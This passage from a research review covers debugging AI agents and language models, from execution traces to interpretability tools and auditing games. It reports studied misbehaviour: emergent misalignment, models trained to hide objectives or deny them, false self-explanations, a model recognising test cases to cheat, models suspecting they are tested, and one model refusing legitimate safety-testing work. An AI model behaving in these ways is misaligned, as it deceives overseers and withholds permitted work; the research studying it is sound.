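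In a more tightly controlled comparison, Yan and colleagues asked twenty people with experience of coding agents to answer ten multiple-choice questions each about ten real traces, five shown in VibeTrace and five as the ordinary log. The questions covered what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it. Participants answered 95% correctly with VibeTrace, taking an average of 44.0 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 99.7 seconds with the log. Every trace appeared in both formats across the group, so the gain cannot be due to VibeTrace being tested on easier traces.

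The experiment tested how well participants could read a session rather than whether they could repair defects. Participants chose from prepared answers to questions about short portions of a session, and the questions directed their attention. Joshi's participants also had a cue, because they knew that every run had failed. Neither study measured whether people would notice a defect in a run that seemed to have succeeded.

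Better understanding may not lead to better repairs. The 103 programmers in *Beyond the Traceback* preferred the rewritten Python error messages but did not reliably fix more bugs with them. Among the more skilled programmers, however, 68% fixed the program with the standard message, 82% with the brief rewrite and 90% with the longer one. Less skilled programmers showed no clear pattern (46%, 54% and 42% respectively). Each person tried only one program, so the groups were small and the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

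The rewrites seem to have helped most with one program, where Python's standard message pointed to the wrong line and the rewrites pointed to the right one. Combined, the published results show that 3 of 9 people fixed that program with the standard message and 11 of 17 with a rewrite. For the other three programs, the success rates were 69% with the standard message and 75% with a rewrite. The samples are too small to be sure, but the results fit the idea that new information about the cause matters more than clearer wording.

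### When another model does the debugging

Developers increasingly give a failure to a second model to fix, and an explanation can help or distract models as well as people. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, studied this in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They made about 260,000 faulty proofs by altering correct ones, for instance by replacing a theorem with a similar one that didn't quite apply. They then trained a small model to both explain the errors and repair the proofs, which raised its repair rate from 1.1% to 27.4%.

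The researchers also gave another model, DeepSeek, faulty proofs, each with an explanation. DeepSeek repaired 4% of them when the explanations came from the untrained model and 29% when they came from the trained one, so the quality of the explanation mattered. But Wang and colleagues call this a small demonstration, and report neither the number of proofs nor DeepSeek's score without an explanation. The training examples also paired each explanation with a suggested fix, such as which theorem to replace. If DeepSeek received similar suggestions, it may have been following instructions rather than using a diagnosis. A version of the small model trained only to repair proofs repaired 31.2% by itself, so passing an explanation to DeepSeek was no better than training for repair directly.

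Raw execution traces, which list the values a program computed as it ran, have been less helpful. *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (Haque, Babkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 repaired faulty programs from three collections, with and without such traces. Adding the trace helped in only two of the six combinations of model and collection, both with GPT-4. In two of the collections, failed repairs tended to have longer traces than successful ones. Traces gave more consistent gains when a model condensed them first.

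Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, offer an explanation based on information theory. Suppose that a program has 32 lines and the fault is equally likely to be on any of them. Identifying the line takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information, and a test that reports only pass or fail provides at most one bit. In general,

I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ)

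where I(L; ·) is the amount of information about the faulty line L in the pass-or-fail result b, the program's output y, or the full trace τ. A trace therefore contains at least as much information as the output. But the inequality does not guarantee that a model can use it, and a long trace can bury the relevant part.

Adnan and Kuhn tested this on tasks that four Qwen2.5 models had failed after an initial attempt and five repairs. The models either tried again with trace values written beside the code or started afresh six times without feedback. The table counts a task once for each model that failed it.

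| Benchmark | Unsolved tasks | Solved by starting afresh | Solved with one trace | Solved with all traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 | 299 | 261 |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 | 21 | 18 |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 | 22 | 20 |

On BigCodeBench, a trace from one failing test helped more than traces from all the failing tests. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 26.7% for one trace, lower than the 29.5% implied by the counts, but both are above the 22.4% for starting afresh. Traces also made the models less likely to resubmit identical code, which happened in 8% of repair attempts with traces and 28% without.

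The column for starting afresh shows that half of the unsolved HumanEval tasks needed only more attempts, not an explanation. A study without this comparison would have greatly overestimated how much the traces helped. To avoid the same error, EvalXRL's scoring subtracts repairs made without an explanation.

Traces did not help on LiveCodeBench, where the algorithmic problems are harder and some tests are hidden. The hidden tests were only part of the reason, since traces gave no real gain on the visible ones either. Adnan and Kuhn conclude that a trace helps when a test exposes a failing input and the fault is a slip, such as a wrong condition. If the model has misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong method, the trace accurately records a program doing the wrong thing. The date script in the invented run misunderstands the task in this way. Its trace would show 03/04/2025 counted under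 March, which looks wrong only to a reader who knows that the day comes first.

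## Can a language model's internals or self-reports expose defects that its answers hide?

A trace contains only what an agent wrote and did. Developers with access to the model can also inspect the numbers it computes while producing an answer, or ask it to explain its behaviour. Both approaches have led developers to real causes of defects. In controlled tests, however, most tools for reading a model's internals added little beyond what well-chosen questions revealed, and a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped only when they were true.

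### Activations, features and attribution

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at every layer. A single activation seldom means anything by itself, because networks seem to represent concepts as directions, which are particular combinations of many activations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to pull these directions apart. It converts a list of activations a into a longer list h, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from it:

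a ≈ b + Σᵢ hᵢdᵢ

Here b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and hᵢ is how strongly that direction is present. Training favours accurate reconstruction with few non-zero hᵢ. Researchers call each hᵢ a feature. They interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, so its label is a judgement that can be wrong.

Attribution estimates which features produced a particular answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, give each feature the score

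δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

where ā is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient g describes how the loss changes with the activations, and the loss is lower the more probable the answer is under the model. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if someone reset the feature to its average level.

Suppose a feature lowers the loss by 0.2 per unit and is 3 units above its average. Its score is 0.6, so resetting it to its average would make the answer about 55% as probable as before. A second feature that lowers the loss by 0.9 per unit but is at its average would score zero. The gradient alone would rank the second feature first, for the same reason that it gave weight to snow in the photo of a husky on grass.

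The score is a straight-line estimate, so it can be inaccurate where the gradient changes quickly. Researchers therefore check it by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction in the activations while the model writes. They then see whether the behaviour changes.

### A diagnosis from odd output to intervention

OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, then asked it for ten quick ways to make money. Its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Betley and colleagues had already found the same effect after training on insecure code and named it emergent misalignment. Ordinary testing revealed the behaviour but did not show why bad car advice should produce it.

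Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the reason in four steps:

1. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after the bad training, and recorded the SAE features each time.
2. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their average activation had risen, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the model with each of these and narrowed the list to the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.
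4. They read the texts that most activated those ten.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) singles out one feature, which it describes as most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or a fictional villain. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers. Subtracting it from the models trained on bad data reduced such answers, almost completely in the model trained on insecure code and less so in the one trained on bad legal information.

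The feature explained how training on one narrow subject could affect unrelated answers. Its activity also distinguished misaligned models from sound ones, sometimes before their sampled answers showed anything wrong. But the repair did not depend on the feature. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its measured misalignment to zero, and a developer could have tried that without examining the model's internals. The researchers also knew from the start which data were bad, so they were looking for the mechanism inside the model rather than an unknown cause.

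Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that the features that change most during training may not be the ones that cause the behaviour. The four steps also require a sound version of the same model for comparison. Their attribution method needs only the faulty model, as long as it sometimes answers the same prompt well and sometimes badly. They computed δ for the good and bad answers and looked for the features where it differed most. They used 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have.

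In both cases, more of the top 100 features could steer the behaviour when features were ranked by attribution than when they were ranked by change in activation. The same feature came first in both cases. The researchers named it "provocative" because it responds to heated political argument. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. Anyone testing only the outputs would probably have treated these as two unrelated faults.

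A search limited to features that become more active after the bad training can miss others that affect behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that several features related to a helpful assistant became less active after this training, and that they also had a causal effect on behaviour.

### Tracing behaviour back to training data

A developer can know which feature is involved without knowing which training examples to fix. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case where the faulty example was known. While solving a geometry problem during training, the model repeatedly worked out that a triangle's area was 24 and then wrote 48, with growing signs of distress in its reasoning. Training had rewarded the model for answering 48 because the label used to assign rewards was wrong.

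Anthropic examined the episode with an attribution graph, a diagram that traces which features fed into others to produce an output. The graph traced the answer back to a feature promoting "48" that was already active while the model was reading the problem. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words, gave 48 as the standard answer to a classic problem. Both results suggest that the model had memorised the answer rather than made an arithmetic error. Solving the triangle by hand would also have exposed the wrong label, so the internal evidence mainly connected the label to the model's behaviour.

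Internal evidence contributed more in a case of unexplained language switching. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English messages in another language. One message came from someone drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. A feature for Russia became active at the word "next", before the word "vodka" appeared, so "vodka" could not have been what first activated it. The activation oracle described the message as broken English probably translated from Russian. Four other transcripts showed the same kind of early guess about other languages.

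Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a newer tool helped researchers find the training data responsible. The tool uses two copies of a model: one turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other estimates the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards estimates that are close to the original activation, which encourages more informative explanations. The explanations can still be false, and they sometimes mention details that appear nowhere in the model's input.

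*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about this work, reports that replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not remove the association with Russian. The researchers then searched the training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in its original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to infer the user's native language from English text and answer in it. Ordinary testing could have catalogued which messages triggered the switch, but the internal evidence showed the researchers what kind of example to search for.

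Internal evidence can also suggest the wrong cause at first. Anthropic gave the model a tool that returned 492 for a calculation whose right answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the model might have been lying deliberately. But the attribution graph showed that the model had already computed 491 while reading the question, and that this outweighed the tool's result. The deception features were active on the tokens after the false report, perhaps because the model detected the discrepancy only after writing it. A developer who looked only at the list of active features would have tried to fix dishonesty, when the immediate problem was a failure to use the tool's output.

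Researchers can apply SAEs to a dataset as well as to a misbehaving model. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used them to search the data behind Tulu-3, a set of openly available models, for spurious correlations. It found that maths prompts in a particular format led the model to add "I hope it is correct" to its answers.

Developers can sometimes find a defect's cause from usage counts and reward scores, without examining the model's internals. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that OpenAI then compared reward scores and found one signal that rated answers mentioning such creatures above otherwise similar answers.

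The repair also tested the diagnosis. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* attributes a drop in goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 to the withdrawal of the personality in March. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. The personality could not be the whole explanation, because the habit had spread through later training data, which OpenAI also had to filter.

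### Searching for behaviours planted in secret

All these investigations began with a visible symptom. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour or objective and ask investigators to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded in a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, where the hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how training scored the model. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and people who know the answer cannot play the same game again.

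Anthropic has since used automated auditors on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. In earlier experiments, tools for reading internals had helped by leading the auditor to the training data that caused the habits. With natural language autoencoders and no access to those data, the auditor identified the motivation in 12–15% of attempts. Without the autoencoders, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading internals.

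AuditBench makes such comparisons on a larger scale. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all the models not to admit their behaviour, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

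| Tools added to ordinary chat | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, user imitation or forced openings, run by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Raw text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User imitation, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Forced openings, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, a separate auditing program | 30.9% |
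| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

User imitation means prompting the model to write the user's next message. It exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, because the users it invented kept claiming to work at Anthropic. None of the tools that read internals helped expose that behaviour.

Those tools did help on the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and had the weaker protection against admissions. Five internal tools averaged 46.9% success there, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger protection, the same tools lowered success by three to four percentage points. Even where internal tools helped, a simpler method sometimes worked better. SAEs raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but forcing the model's replies to begin with text written by a second model raised it to 15.

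The scoring was generous because the agent could submit ten guesses and needed only one to be correct. The agent received no penalty for up to nine false alarms, all of which a developer would have to investigate.

### Weak tools or poor use?

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool's output could be informative on its own without improving the agent's results, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. Much of the gap arose because the agent used its tools poorly. The agent never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could force the opening words of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would have written anyway. Using a second model to generate varied prompts fixed much of this, which is why the assisted versions did so well.

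Other tools misled the agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target roughly a third as often as agents with chat alone, and many pursued suspicions they got from the summaries. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have.

The agent could also fail to follow up on good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that recognised the test cases. SAEs picked out features for the format of competitive programming problems, an excellent clue, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Similarly, the expert would never ask MYCIN about *Klebsiella* without having already thought of it. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, might do better.

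In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which a tool's failure is less likely to be due to poor use. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden rule that used between one and four of the ten fields in each case. One group of models gave no reasons, another learned to state the true rule, and a third learned to state a false rule based on entirely different fields. GPT-5.1 then guessed the rule from ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and another model applied that guess to new cases.

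Every method received the same ten decisions. This matters because a tool can look useful merely by making up for poor questioning. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what a tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The right-hand side depends on how much information the tool's output W adds about the model's decision Y on a new case X, beyond what the observed decisions D and the model's own explanation V provide. If the explanation gives the whole rule, W adds no information and the possible gain is zero.

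| Extra information | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Search for matching decision trees (no internals) | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

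Only gradients and relevance patching, a refinement of gradient attribution, consistently did better than the ten decisions alone. Zhong and colleagues also measured the tools' signals without relying on GPT-5.1 to interpret them. Scores from the two gradient methods distinguished the fields in the rule from the others with an AUC above 0.79. The SAE scores had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than chance, so even a more capable investigator could have learned little from them. Someone might still find a better way to turn SAE features into scores. The models were also small, with about two billion parameters, and the rules were much neater than most real defects.

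When the models gave false reasons, a search for decision trees that fit the ten examples (last row of the table) nearly matched relevance patching without reading any internals. The search had an unfair advantage because it considered only trees, and the rule was a tree. But its score shows that GPT-5.1 had not used all the information in the examples, and that better reasoning about the same evidence could provide some of what internal tools add.

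When models gave no reasons, relevance patching raised the score for naming the right fields from 61.6% to 78.4%, but it raised accuracy on new cases by only 4.7 points. Ten examples often leave a rule's exact thresholds unclear even when its fields are known. A developer who can run more cases may mostly need to know which fields to vary.

In AuditBench, the agent failed to make good use of helpful tools, whereas in Pando most of the tools gave little help. An automated research agent tried 78 ways to improve on Pando's methods in about 25 hours, but beat relevance patching by only one or two points of accuracy.

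### What a model's own account leaves out

In Pando, a model's explanation was the most useful single source when it was true, raising the investigator's score by nearly nine points. False explanations lowered the score by about two points and led the investigator to name irrelevant fields more often than chance would predict. The investigator had no independent way to tell true explanations from false ones. Zhong and colleagues had trained the models that gave false explanations to mislead, so the result measures how much harm false explanations do, not how common they are.

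A model's stated reasoning can expose a defect without any special tool. OpenAI also produced emergent misalignment in o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. That reasoning sometimes included references to taking on a "bad boy" persona, which is close to what the SAE revealed in GPT-4o.

A model's failure to report a defect is weak evidence that the defect is absent, because a denial mostly reflects how the model was trained to answer the question. Many AuditBench models readily disclosed their hidden behaviours before the researchers trained them not to. Afterwards they disclosed them far less often but still behaved the same way. Asking is still worth trying because it takes little effort.

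The clearest figures on what models omit from their answers concern whether a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders found signs of this suspicion 16% of the time in one test of destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark, and below 1% in real conversations. These are estimates from a tool that can produce false descriptions, and artificial prompts might lead it to mention tests regardless of what the model computed.

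Anthropic strengthened the evidence for this finding by steering Opus 4.6 away from representing its situation as a test. The model then cooperated more often with simulated misuse in automated audits, while steering in random directions had smaller effects or none. Its ordinary audit scores had therefore probably made it look somewhat safer than it was. In three other tests, including one where it had a chance to blackmail someone, the model showed almost no misbehaviour with or without steering.

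A model's internals can sometimes support an explanation that seems doubtful. Opus 4.6 refused to help make safety tests more realistic, saying that this would undermine safety testing. The reason made so little sense that Anthropic wondered whether it was a cover story. But features for harmful and deceptive requests were active while the model was still reading the request, and no new features for concealment appeared when it gave its reason. The model seems to have refused because it misclassified the task. A feature's absence is weaker evidence than its presence, since the sparse autoencoder (SAE) may have no feature for that kind of concealment.

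### Could an intervention prove the explanation wrong?

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (May 2026) argues that an interpretation must be falsifiable, meaning that some targeted test could show it to be wrong. An interpretation without a testable prediction may sound convincing, but it only redescribes the model's behaviour and is no use for debugging. For example, a developer who concludes that a feature causes bad answers should be able to predict how changing that feature will change the answers.

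The argument lists three common failures: a feature may affect several behaviours instead of one, an intervention may work on some inputs and fail on similar ones, or several features may seem to explain the same behaviour equally well. SAE features also depend on the text used to find them. In one experiment, a refusal feature found in chat data did not carry over to ordinary web text.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested whether OpenAI's "provocative" feature can cause misaligned answers by adding it to a sound model. The model misbehaved more, as their hypothesis predicted, and the increase was far larger than random features typically produced. The experiment could easily have come out the other way, so the causal claim was falsifiable and survived the test.

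The evidence gives much weaker support to the stronger claim that the feature *is* the defect. The feature also drives undesirable endorsement, so it is not specific to one behaviour. Many of the other top 100 features could steer misalignment too, so there is no principled way to single one out as the root cause. Removing the feature might also damage the model's ability to discuss politics, since it normally responds to heated political writing, and might leave other routes to misalignment open.

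The diagnosis that a geometry problem was mislabeled in training is more specific, although Anthropic supported it only with readings of the model's internals and did no steering test. If it is correct, fixing the label and retraining would stop the model from persistently answering 48, and suppressing the "48" feature in the existing model should allow it to answer 24. If retraining worked but suppression didn't, the developer would have fixed the defect while misunderstanding its mechanism.
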